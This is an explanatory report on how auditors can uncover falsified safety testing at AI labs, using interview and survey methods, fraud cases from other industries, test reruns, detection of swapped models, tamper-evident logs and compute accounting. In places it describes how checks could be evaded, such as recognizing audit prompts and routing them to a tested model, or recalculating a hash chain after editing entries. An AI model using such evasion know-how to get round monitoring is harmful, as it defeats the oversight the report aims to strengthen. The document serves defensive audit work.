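Suppose a reviewer of the invented lab has computing records showing that the last biological-weapons test ended on March 3 and that training continued until March 24. The reviewer wants to know what the head of testing will say about the three weeks of training after that test.

Before the interview, the reviewer lists possible innocent explanations for the evidence. For example, the team may have repeated the tests on another computer cluster or logged a later run under a different model name. The reviewer checks as many of these explanations as possible, because the method depends on the evidence being right.

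The interview begins with an open request, such as "Take me through the testing of this model, from the first run to sign-off." The reviewer doesn't interrupt or mention the records. If the account leaves out the date, the reviewer asks narrower questions about which version the team tested, who started the last run, where the results are, when the run finished and whether training changed the model afterwards. These questions also cover the innocent explanations, so someone who has already said all the tests ran on one cluster can't easily claim later that the missing run was on another.

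The reviewer reveals the evidence only after this, starting with the vaguest version. The reviewer might first mention having some information about when the tests ran, then say that it comes from the computing records, and finally give the two dates. The head of testing can explain or correct the account at each step. An honest person may remember a new detail, and a liar may change the story in a way the reviewer can check.

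| Answer before seeing the records | What it could mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, and we didn't repeat the tests | An open departure, perhaps under a convenient reading of the policy | Who decided this, and when |
| March 3, on the final version | The testing team didn't know that training continued | Whether anyone told the team |
| About March 25, on the final version | A lie, a bad memory or a run missing from the records | Computer use and result files from March 24 onward |
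| I don't remember | Caution, forgetting or evasion | Calendar entries and messages from that month |

The second interview answer helps distinguish an honest error from concealment, which the computing records can't do. It is especially useful if messages later show that someone did tell the head of testing about the extra training.

Small contradictions deserve little weight. Getting a date wrong by two days after several months is ordinary forgetting, but a detailed description of a test that never took place is much harder to explain as an innocent mistake.

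The method has two weaknesses at an AI lab. It can't reveal a gap unless the reviewer already has some independent fact, and staff may know which facts the reviewer has, because the lab supplied the records and may log every file opened. To obscure what they know, reviewers can hide the important request among others, such as by requesting computing records for several months and several models. They should also avoid pretending to have evidence, because an employee who catches the bluff will have good reason to distrust their promises, including confidentiality.

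### Asking without exposing anyone

Some employees would tell the truth if nobody could trace the answer to them. Indirect questioning protects them by making each answer ambiguous. The reviewer can then estimate how many people know of a deviation without learning who they are.

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first version, called randomized response, in 1965. In a simple later variant, each employee privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "Do you know of a required test that the lab skipped in the past year?" Anyone who rolls a one says yes, and anyone who rolls a six says no, whatever the truth. Everyone else answers honestly. A yes may therefore mean only that the person rolled a one.

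Let π be the share of employees who know of a skipped test and λ the share who say yes. One-sixth of the staff say yes because of the die, and two-thirds answer truthfully, so

λ = 1/6 + (2/3)π

Rearranging gives

π = (λ − 1/6) / (2/3)

Suppose 120 employees take part and 32 say yes. The die should account for about 20 of these. The other 12 come from the roughly 80 people who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 12/80, or 15%.

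With the added noise, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 27%. If the same number of people had answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be about 6 points. The estimate also measures how many people know of a deviation, not how many deviations occurred. One skipped test that 18 employees know about would produce the same 15% as 18 skipped tests each known to a different employee.

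A list experiment hides each employee's answer in a total. Half the employees see four harmless statements and report how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus a statement about knowing of a skipped test. If the second group's average is 0.15 higher, about 15% of employees know of a skipped test. But totals vary from person to person, and if their standard deviation is 1, a comparison of two groups of 60 has a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. Reducing it to 12 points would take more than 1,000 employees.

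*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, 2005) combined six studies that checked each person's answer against a record. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response, compared with 49% with other methods.

Later results on randomized response are mixed. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people how they had voted in a Mississippi referendum on abortion and compared the estimates with the official count. Direct questions badly underestimated the sensitive vote, while randomized response came close. But Höglinger and Jann, in *More Is Not Always Better* (2018), asked 6,505 online participants whether they had cheated in a dice game and found that several versions of randomized response did no better than a direct question.

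One reason the method fails is that people don't trust the die. An honest employee who rolls a one has to say yes, which sounds like an accusation against the company, and may say no instead. If all 20 people who rolled a one in the example did this, the reviewer would count 12 yeses and estimate that minus 10% of the staff knew of a skipped test. That result is impossible, so the reviewer would at least know something had gone wrong. If only some of the 20 said no, the estimate would be too low but look normal.

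The method also fails in small teams, where a lab's most useful witnesses work. In a team of 12, the reviewer would expect four yeses if three people knew of a skipped test, but the die alone would produce four or more about one time in eight if nobody knew. The method gives employees only partial protection. In the company-wide example, someone who says yes has a 47% chance of knowing about a skipped test, compared with 15% for employees in general. A manager who saw individual answers could use that, so the reviewer should collect them without names and keep them away from the lab.

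Indirect questions are therefore most useful when put to a whole company, as an early sign of whether to investigate further. Private interviews are better for a team of 12.

### Anthropic's staff survey

Even an ordinary survey can go wrong after people have answered it. Early in 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate its research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR found inadequate as evidence. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

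Three of the 16 employees first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, as METR noted from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. In its first review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. During its second, it learned that only four had. The fifth had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, according to METR.

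Anthropic said these employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That is plausible because the question was hard. METR was concerned that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to expect that the pressure was strong in this case, but it acknowledged in the second review that it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

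Following up with only these five could bias the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, but nobody is reported to have asked them to reconsider. Errors that made the model look dangerous were therefore more likely to be corrected than errors that made it look safe.

The questionnaire was also worded in a way that favoured a reassuring answer. Employees could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher level of safeguards. The central question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely".

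None of this shows that Anthropic concealed anything. It published the original split, which is how METR knew to ask about it. METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of its own tests and months of public use.

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Before anyone sees the answers, a compliance reviewer could also set a rule that everyone gets the same follow-up questions. An outsider should ask these questions, and the report should include both the first and final answers.

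### Whom to interview, and in what order

Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about compliance problems they have not reported to senior management. But reviewers have to find the right employees, and a lab's list of suggested interviewees is a poor way to find them.

Suppose five of a lab's 60 employees know that it skipped a test, and each has a 20% chance (an illustrative figure) of admitting this in a private interview. If a reviewer interviews 12 employees at random, the chance that at least one admits it is about 19%. If the reviewer interviews all five who know, the chance is about 67%. Both results assume that the five decide independently. If a manager has persuaded them all to keep quiet, the chances could be much lower.

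The reviewer can't know in advance who the five are but can make a good guess from the records. Good candidates include whoever started the test runs, maintained the computing cluster, wrote the system card or approved the release. People who left the team shortly before or after the launch are also worth finding because they no longer depend on the same manager, although some may have signed confidentiality agreements or still own company shares.

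It usually makes sense to start with the engineers and end with the people who signed off. Engineers can explain what the records mean and point to others, which gives the reviewer more facts to hold back in later interviews. If the head of testing goes first, the rest of the team may learn the questions within hours. But engineers may also warn their managers. Interviewing the key people separately on the same day gives staff less time to alert each other.

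Agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* found no clear difference between groups of liars and groups of truth-tellers in how well their members' accounts matched. Preparation doesn't prove much either. *Come lie with me*, a thesis on group deception, found by observing pairs prepare for interviews that honest pairs also worked on establishing a story. If three engineers all say "we test all our models before release", someone may have coached them, or they may have read the same policy page.

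A better response to coaching is to ask for details that someone can check. An engineer who really ran a test can usually name the results folder, the colleague who helped and the problem that delayed it. Brennen and Magnussen report that truth-tellers give more checkable details than liars, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. They don't think the evidence is strong enough to judge an individual by how many details they give. But a reviewer doesn't need to count details, because each one leads to a record the reviewer can check. The reviewer can also ask what the company told people about the interview and request copies of any briefing notes.

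No manager or company lawyer should attend the interviews, but employees should be free to bring their own lawyer. The reviewer should interview enough people, including some from unrelated teams, that an invitation doesn't single anyone out. It also helps to keep the interviews similar in length, because colleagues will notice if one person's takes three hours and everyone else's takes 40 minutes.

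In a team of three, managers can work out who said what even if the report leaves out names. Where possible, the reviewer should use the interview to find a record and then cite only the record. If an engineer says that the team tested the wrong checkpoint, the reviewer can compare the tested and released files for every model released that year. The comparison exposes the mismatch without showing which model the tip was about.

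A written promise not to retaliate helps, but a lab can still punish someone months later by denying a promotion or moving them to a dull project. The reviewer could contact interviewees again after six months and compare their pay, roles and departures with those of colleagues who weren't interviewed. This also gives people another chance to talk, because someone who said nothing in the interview may have changed jobs by then or decided to volunteer what they know.

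## Which evidence exposed falsified records in other industries?

An interviewer does best with a reliable fact that the company could not have influenced. Such facts are hard to find when the people hiding something also keep the records, but investigators in other fields have found them. Volkswagen's diesel cars, air quality reports from Chinese cities and the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard all passed official checks until someone compared them with evidence from another source.

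### Cars that could detect a test

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that fully turned on the emissions controls only during official tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008 may have had the software.

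The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but Volkswagen's software made the car run differently during the test than on the road, so nobody had to change a results file. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that these signals "precisely track" the federal test procedure.

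Official checks missed the software for about six years. Manufacturers tested some of their own cars after sale, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year at its laboratory, picking some at random. Volkswagen could not predict which cars the EPA would choose, but it knew how the EPA would test them. A test of an affected car therefore had almost no chance of revealing the software, and testing all 482,000 cars the same way would probably have found nothing.

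The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 on the road as well as in the laboratory. On a road, a driver turns the wheel and changes speed unpredictably, so Volkswagen's software treated the trip as ordinary driving and cut back the emissions controls. Volkswagen had no good defense against this kind of measurement, because to pass a test that looks just like normal driving, a car has to keep its controls on during normal driving, as the law required.

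A faulty part could also have caused the high readings, so they did not prove cheating. But according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the 2014 analysis found excess emissions both in older cars and in newer ones with a different kind of exhaust treatment. This made a single faulty part a less likely explanation. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated further. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The road tests had exposed the gap, but regulators with legal powers had to question the company to establish that it had created the gap on purpose.

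A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might add tests to look for similar software. A reviewer who only reruns an AI lab's published tests is in the position the EPA was in before that warning, because the lab could prepare a model specifically for those tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of checking only the ones a company has chosen.

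### Pollution readings in Chinese cities

City governments in China used to control the collection of their own air quality data, and staff compiled much of it by hand. Officials had a reason to report low pollution figures because they wanted their cities to look clean. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason when the polluting plants chose and paid them.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the pollution that cities reported just before and just after switching to automatic monitors, a method called regression discontinuity. Weather and season affect the air, but there is no reason to expect them to change it abruptly on the day a city switches. A national event couldn't easily explain the result either, because cities switched on different days.

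In 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately after monitoring became automatic and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had been about 26% too low. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change, which suggests the low figures had led them to take too few precautions.

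The jump doesn't show how much of the gap was deliberate. Old equipment or careless work could also produce low readings, and Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information biased and imperfect. The method also measures the gap only when the change happened, so it can't show when the false reporting began.

Automation helped by removing a step at which officials could change a reading before it was reported, but it didn't prevent tampering with the air around the instrument. Officials at a monitoring station in Xi'an allegedly covered its sensors with cotton, according to Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors*. The sensors could then have accurately measured the filtered air and transmitted the results. The scheme came to light because a national oversight body became suspicious of the readings.

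In 2016 the central government transferred control of data collection from the cities to outside operators. This removes one conflict of interest but may create another, since a city can try to win over the operator. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* investigates this possibility. The government also planned to add satellite and airborne sensors to the network. Local officials can't tamper with a satellite as they can with a ground monitor, for example by covering it with cotton. For the same reason, satellite data could reveal dirtier air on days when American monitoring stations were off.

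### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments. In parts of its business, it referred customers to partner companies, which handled the payments and owed Wirecard a commission. Much of this money supposedly went into escrow accounts that a trustee in Asia managed for Wirecard. On June 22, 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow was missing, according to the *Fast track peer review report* by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. Wirecard filed for insolvency three days later.

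The accounting firm EY accepted Wirecard's accounts without reservations for more than a decade, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

Journalists at the *Financial Times* found serious problems at Wirecard without access to its bank accounts. They obtained internal documents that listed 34 customers of one partner and contacted the companies named. Eight had shut down before the payments recorded next to their names, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of other customers.

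Wirecard's supervisory board then hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how the firm tried to trace the partners' payments from 2016 to 2018. KPMG could match €85 million to bank statements, all from Wirecard's own subsidiary, Wirecard Bank. For about €1 billion more, it received letters from the trustee stating the balances, but no statements or confirmations from the bank that supposedly held the money. Bank statements supported only about 8% of the total.

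The trustee's letters matched Wirecard's books exactly because Wirecard's accountants copied the balance from the letter into the books each quarter. Comparing the two therefore could not show an auditor whether the balance was real.

KPMG concluded in April 2020 that it could not determine whether the Wirecard revenues under investigation existed. Within hours of receiving the report, Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no "incriminating evidence" of balance sheet forgery (Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020)). An AI lab could present an inconclusive review in the same way, so readers need to know what the reviewer tried to check but couldn't.

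The false picture lasted until mid-June, when EY told Germany's financial regulator that it had received incorrect confirmations for the €1.9 billion. The bank documents were apparently forged, according to a draft dissenting opinion by three opposition parties in the German parliament, *Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021).

Parliament also appointed a special investigator, Martin Wambach, whose team examined 90 gigabytes of EY's data. He found that EY seemed to have checked the existence and amount of the partner revenue only indirectly in the 2018 audit, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, EY had relied on executives' verbal assurances for key questions in earlier audits. EY's auditors had missed warning signs, but they had also collected documents that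 looked like good evidence and agreed with each other.

Germany's financial regulator also wrongly trusted Wirecard. In 2019, it temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares, which lent weight to Wirecard's claim that it was the victim of market manipulation, as Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021) reported.

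Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) later found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as banks and listed firms, though the firm could appeal. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke a reviewer's accreditation.

### Outside evidence and who delivers it

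Auditing standards rank evidence by how easily a company could have influenced it. Under AS 1105, the American standard on audit evidence, information from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than information from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. The international standard, ISA 500, has a similar ranking.

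A bank's letter about a client's balance should therefore be strong evidence, but it loses most of its value if the client can influence who writes it or how it reaches the auditor. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 8. Sitzung* (2020) records Alexander Geschonneck of KPMG telling a parliamentary inquiry that an auditor who wants independent proof can't ask the company under examination to fetch it. He said the auditor has to send the request directly to the bank and get the reply directly from it, so that nobody can alter either one on the way.

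KPMG's trip to Manila in March 2020 shows how hard it can be to verify a company's records. Two investigators from its German team and a local colleague went to see the new trustee, a lawyer who had supposedly taken over Wirecard's escrow accounts. Wirecard's chief operating officer and two other employees went with them. The lawyer met the group for about an hour and said he had opened accounts for Wirecard, but produced no documents and couldn't name the Wirecard companies that owned the money.

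The group then visited two bank branches for a few minutes each. An employee at each branch said the accounts existed, but neither provided anything in writing. The employee at the second branch had briefly attended the earlier meeting with the trustee. She also appeared, from her name, to have signed a written confirmation that arrived weeks before. The investigators met all three seemingly outside sources, the lawyer and the two banks, on a trip with Wirecard's own executives, and one bank employee already had a connection to the trustee.

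The branches referred KPMG to the banks' head offices for records. Later that month, EY received confirmations that named Wirecard companies as the owners of the money, and it sent scans to KPMG. KPMG still refused to treat the matter as settled, and it was right, because the money was missing. It wanted a direct reply from the departments that normally handled such requests, but it had not received one when it finished its report. KPMG attributed the delay to the pandemic.

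A reviewer of an AI lab faces a similar difficulty whenever the lab forwards an outside tester's report or suggests whom to call at the testing organization. The reviewer should find the tester's contact details independently, write to someone the lab did not suggest, and ask for a copy of the report as the tester first sent it.

### Four questions to ask of any source

The interests of whoever produced the evidence matter more than who employed them. Wirecard's trustee worked outside the company but depended on it for business. The West Virginia researchers didn't depend on Volkswagen, and neither did the group that commissioned them. A source with no stake can still be mistaken, but it has less reason to err in the company's favor.

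**Who could alter it?** The answer includes everyone who handled the evidence before it reached the reviewer. Almost all the documents KPMG received were electronic copies that it couldn't authenticate. The reviewer should also ask who could tamper with the thing being measured, because the officials in Xi'an could have produced false data without altering any files.

A routine record made before a dispute began is harder to fake than one that appears after a reviewer asks for it. KPMG wanted minutes of Wirecard's quarterly meetings with its partners, and the company said no formal minutes existed from before 2018. On April 23, 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report, Wirecard's auditor, EY, handed over minutes for 2016 and 2017. Someone may have overlooked them earlier, but a reviewer would want proof of when they were written, such as an old backup or an email with the minutes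 attached. Even an early record can be false if the motive to falsify it came first. Volkswagen, for example, had a reason to cheat before it ran its first official test.

Matching records are stronger evidence when more separate parties hold them, because a forger would have to change them all. KPMG received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 from a platform that Wirecard controlled. They agreed to within 0.017% with statements from Wirecard's partners, but those partners' business was itself under investigation. KPMG had found no sign of forgery in the data, but it still planned to compare the totals with payments received and to ask a sample of merchants to confirm their transactions. Passing those checks with false records would have required help from people at many other companies.

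| Evidence in the Wirecard case | Who made it? | Who could alter it? | Did it exist before the motive? | What would have to match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee's balance letters | A trustee working for Wirecard | The trustee, and anyone who passed them on | No | Wirecard's books, which copied them |
| Minutes for 2016 and 2017 | Wirecard and its partners | Both, and anyone who held the files | Unclear, as they surfaced in 2020 | The partners' statements |
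| December 2019 transaction data | Wirecard's platform | Wirecard | No | The partners' statements |
| Head-office bank records | The banks, for their own use | Bank staff | Yes, if routine | The banks' ledgers and other banks' transfer records |

These questions apply to evidence that helps the company. A company's own record that counts against it deserves more trust, because people rarely forge proof of their own wrongdoing. If an AI lab's files contain a failed test that its system card leaves out, the lab probably didn't invent the failure.

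Even a source that does well on all four questions may not be evidence for the claim being checked. KPMG looked up 33 companies listed as customers of one Wirecard partner and found 32 of them in official company registers. Wirecard probably couldn't alter those registers, but they showed only that the companies existed, not that the companies had made any payments through the partner.

### Judgments with no agreed measure

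Investigators in these cases could compare the records with a quantity that everyone knew how to measure. Laboratory and roadside teams both measure nitrogen oxides by weight, and a bank account either contains €1.9 billion or doesn't. Some questions about AI labs are equally clear, such as whether the lab tested the same file it released. Many others require judgment, such as whether an argument that a risk is low is strong enough, and two competent teams can disagree about them without either having falsified anything.

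Independent evidence can't settle that kind of disagreement, but it can show whether the lab honestly reported the facts behind its judgment. Suppose the invented lab's release committee decided that the March 24 checkpoint was safe. A second team might reach a different conclusion from the same results, but that wouldn't prove concealment. If a record that the head of testing couldn't edit shows that the committee never received the worse scores from a partial rerun, the reviewer has found an omission that a difference of opinion can't explain.

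## Which records at an AI lab are hardest to falsify?

A reviewer with limited time should start with evidence that the people under review can't easily change. At the invented lab, the head of testing could edit the system card and the results folder, but probably not the computing records or the released model. The table ranks ten sources from hardest to easiest to falsify. The ranking is a judgment based on who makes each record and who could alter it, so it would change at a lab where, for example, the testing team also ran the computing cluster.

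| Source | What it can show | Who controls it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deployed model | How the model behaves now | The lab, though customers use it every day | Sending the reviewer's requests to a different model |
| 2. Suppliers' invoices | How many chips or hours of computing the lab paid for | The supplier and the lab's finance staff | An undisclosed supplier, or chips the lab already owns |
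| 3. Stored model versions | What an earlier version could do | Training and security staff | Deleting a version, or handing over a different file |
| 4. Computing-job logs | Which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips | Infrastructure staff | Misleading job names, unlisted machines, or an administrator's edits |
| 5. Code history | When someone changed a test or its settings | Engineers, with copies on many computers | False dates, or work outside the shared code |
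| 6. Messages | Who knew what, and when | Employees and the IT department | Deletion, private phones, or talking instead |
| 7. Raw evaluation outputs | What the model answered in each test | The testing team | Dropping bad runs, or testing the wrong version |
| 8. Meeting minutes | What a committee recorded as its decision | The committee and management | Leaving out objections, or writing the minutes later |
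| 9. Evaluation summaries | How staff presented the results | The testing team and management | Selective reporting |
| 10. Policy documents | What the lab promised | The policy team | Ignoring them in practice |

The deployed model is the hardest to falsify because a lab can't easily change it for a reviewer without changing it for everyone else. But it can't show who approved the release. Messages rank sixth, yet they may be the only written evidence that someone knew about a problem. Policy documents rank last because they are evidence only of what a lab promised, and a lab can publish a genuine policy that nobody follows.

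Invoices are useful because someone outside the lab writes them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes financial and procurement records as well suited to uncovering training that an organization hides by spreading it over many sites. These records are less informative about a lab that owns its chips, since the lab pays for them once and can then use them for anything.

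### Running the tests again

Repeating the test is the most direct way to check a reported result. The reviewer chooses some of the lab's evaluations, reruns them with the stored version of the model and the original test code, and compares the new scores with those in the system card.

Scores vary a little between runs because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the reviewer should run each test several times. Suppose the system card reports that the model solved 41% of a set of hard biology problems, but five new runs give scores between 52% and 56%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The lab may have tested another version, given the model fewer attempts, or reported the wrong number. The original code and settings should help the reviewer find out which.

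If the lab ran 30 evaluations and misreported two, rerunning ten at random gives a 56% chance of including at least one of those two. Evaluations that scored close to a threshold are worth rerunning even if the random sample misses them.

A rerun can't show that the lab ran the test on time. If the March 24 checkpoint scored well below every threshold, the release would look much less dangerous, but nobody at the lab knew that on launch day, and the lab still broke its promise to test the model first.

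The lab could also give the reviewer a tamer model than the one it released. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps prevent this because changing even one number in the model produces a different code. If the lab gives an outsider the hash on release day, the reviewer can later confirm that the stored file matches it. The lab would have to keep its checkpoints, but that is affordable, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes.

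Secret tests are better still, because the lab can't prepare a model for them. But sending the questions to the lab's servers reveals them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this by putting both the questions and the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The evaluator can then test the model without getting a copy of it or showing the lab the questions.

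Trask and colleagues ran a pilot that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, on unpublished questions about dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. They put the extra computing at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

The pilot still depended on trusting Google, where many of the paper's authors work. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not have all of it inspected or automatically checked for leaks. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services confirmed that it was running the right software. The setup also used a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many linked chips.

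### Is the released model the one that was tested?

A reviewer who has both files can compare their hashes. Watchdogs and customers usually can't get the files, but they can send requests to the released model and run a statistical test on its replies.

The method is a two-sample test. The reviewer sends the same prompt repeatedly to the tested model and to the released one, and measures how much the two sets of replies differ. Even two sets from the same model will differ slightly. To see how much difference to expect by chance, the reviewer pools all the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference each time. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits produce a difference as large as the original one, a difference that large would occur about 1% of the time if the models were the same, so they are probably different.

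Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap version. Their prompt is the single letter "x". They ask for one token, which is a word or part of a word, together with the log-probabilities, numbers that express how likely the model was to choose each of several tokens. They send the prompt ten times to each model and average the numbers for each token. If a and b are the two models' averages for a token, and k is the number of tokens, the difference between the models is

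S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

The researchers altered small open models in 58 ways, including training them further and deleting some of their parameters. An altered model had a higher value of S than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test could detect a single step of ordinary further training, though it did worse with a kind of training that changes a model less. Three more weeks of training at the invented lab would involve thousands of steps.

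The same team then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but couldn't confirm them. It names four providers that it contacted. Two said they couldn't share details and two didn't answer.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its text output alone. The method doesn't need log-probabilities, which only 23% of the services the team could reach returned. The team looked for prompts where two possible first words were almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can then determine which one it outputs. With five such prompts, each sent three times, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. The team monitored 53 services for 23 days, and eight appeared to change. A provider's public notice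 confirmed that one of the eight had switched to an entirely different model.

These tests also react to new chips or server software, so an alarm is a reason to question the lab, not proof that it swapped the model. Frequent testing adds false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise three or four false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

A provider that gives most users the advertised model and some users another one is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The reviewer needs a copy of the advertised model to measure how unlikely that model was to write each reply. Too many unlikely replies suggest that another model wrote some of them.

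With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. But the detection rate never exceeded 7% when the other model was the previous release, running on its developer's own platform and giving long replies, even if it wrote a quarter of the replies.

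That failure matters for AI labs because two checkpoints of one model, three weeks apart, may be even more alike than two releases. A text-only test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a lab released the checkpoint it tested. The log-probability test looks more promising, but the lab would have to return the probabilities.

A cooperating lab can make the comparison much stronger by sharing the random numbers its model used to choose tokens. A reviewer with a trusted copy of the model can then check whether the copy makes the same choices. According to *DiFR* (2025), 5,000 to 10,000 tokens are enough to reliably detect a wrongly configured model this way.

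If a test sends the letter "x" every hour, an uncooperative lab could recognize it and send only those requests to the tested model. To make tests harder to recognize, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

Secure enclaves could prove which model is in use by signing a hash of it, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services that sell access to models, offered customers this kind of proof.

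### Logs that expose later changes

A tamper-evident log makes it possible to notice when someone changes an old entry. The computer calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash before it. If H is the hash function, then

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

and so on. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working prototype for AI models, which an auditor can search for every approval of a deployment.

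Suppose the invented lab's log has 500 entries, and entry 120 records that a committee approved the model on March 26, two days after its release. In April someone changes the date to March 20. The entry's text no longer matches its hash. Recalculating that hash would break the link to entry 121, so they would have to recalculate every later hash too, through entry 500.

But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all 381 hashes from entry 120 onward in less than a second, and the new chain will be consistent. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes such a log for robots, makes the same point and recommends keeping the latest hash in a separate trusted service. If the lab sends its latest hash to the reviewer every evening, the altered chain won't match the hash the reviewer received on the evening of March 26. The reviewer can't work out the entries from the hash, so the lab reveals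 nothing by sending it. Someone at the lab can still rewrite entries made since the last message, but sending the hash more often would leave less time for that.

A hash chain does not protect against an entry that was false when it was written. If the head of testing writes "final version tested" on March 24 when nobody has tested it, the chain preserves that sentence just as well as a true one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the software that runs an AI agent and records what it does. They made the software leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed its check all 28 times.

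Such a log also doesn't show when someone has failed to make an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes another log of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Comparing a log with a second one kept by other people can expose both problems. Dai and colleagues stored a separate copy of everything that passed between the agent software and the model, then compared it with the software's own record. In one set of tests, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. An AI model that read records without the second log detected only about half of the alterations. At a lab, the testing team could keep the first log while the infrastructure team keeps the second at a gateway that every request to the model passes through.

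Even with good logs, disproving compliance is easier than proving it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent. One email with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals disproves the claim. To support it, an auditor also needs evidence that the agent sent no unrecorded emails. Similarly, one model in use without an approval shows that a lab bypassed its release gate, but a lab with a thousand recorded approvals could still have released another model without one.

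### Accounting for computing

Compute accounting compares the work that a lab's chips could have done with the work the lab says they did. A large difference may mean that the lab trained or ran a model it didn't declare. The work the chips could have done is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice (the utilization), and the time.

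Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilization for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

If the lab's declared runs add up to 8 × 10^24 operations, about 2.4 × 10^24 are missing, or 23% of the total.

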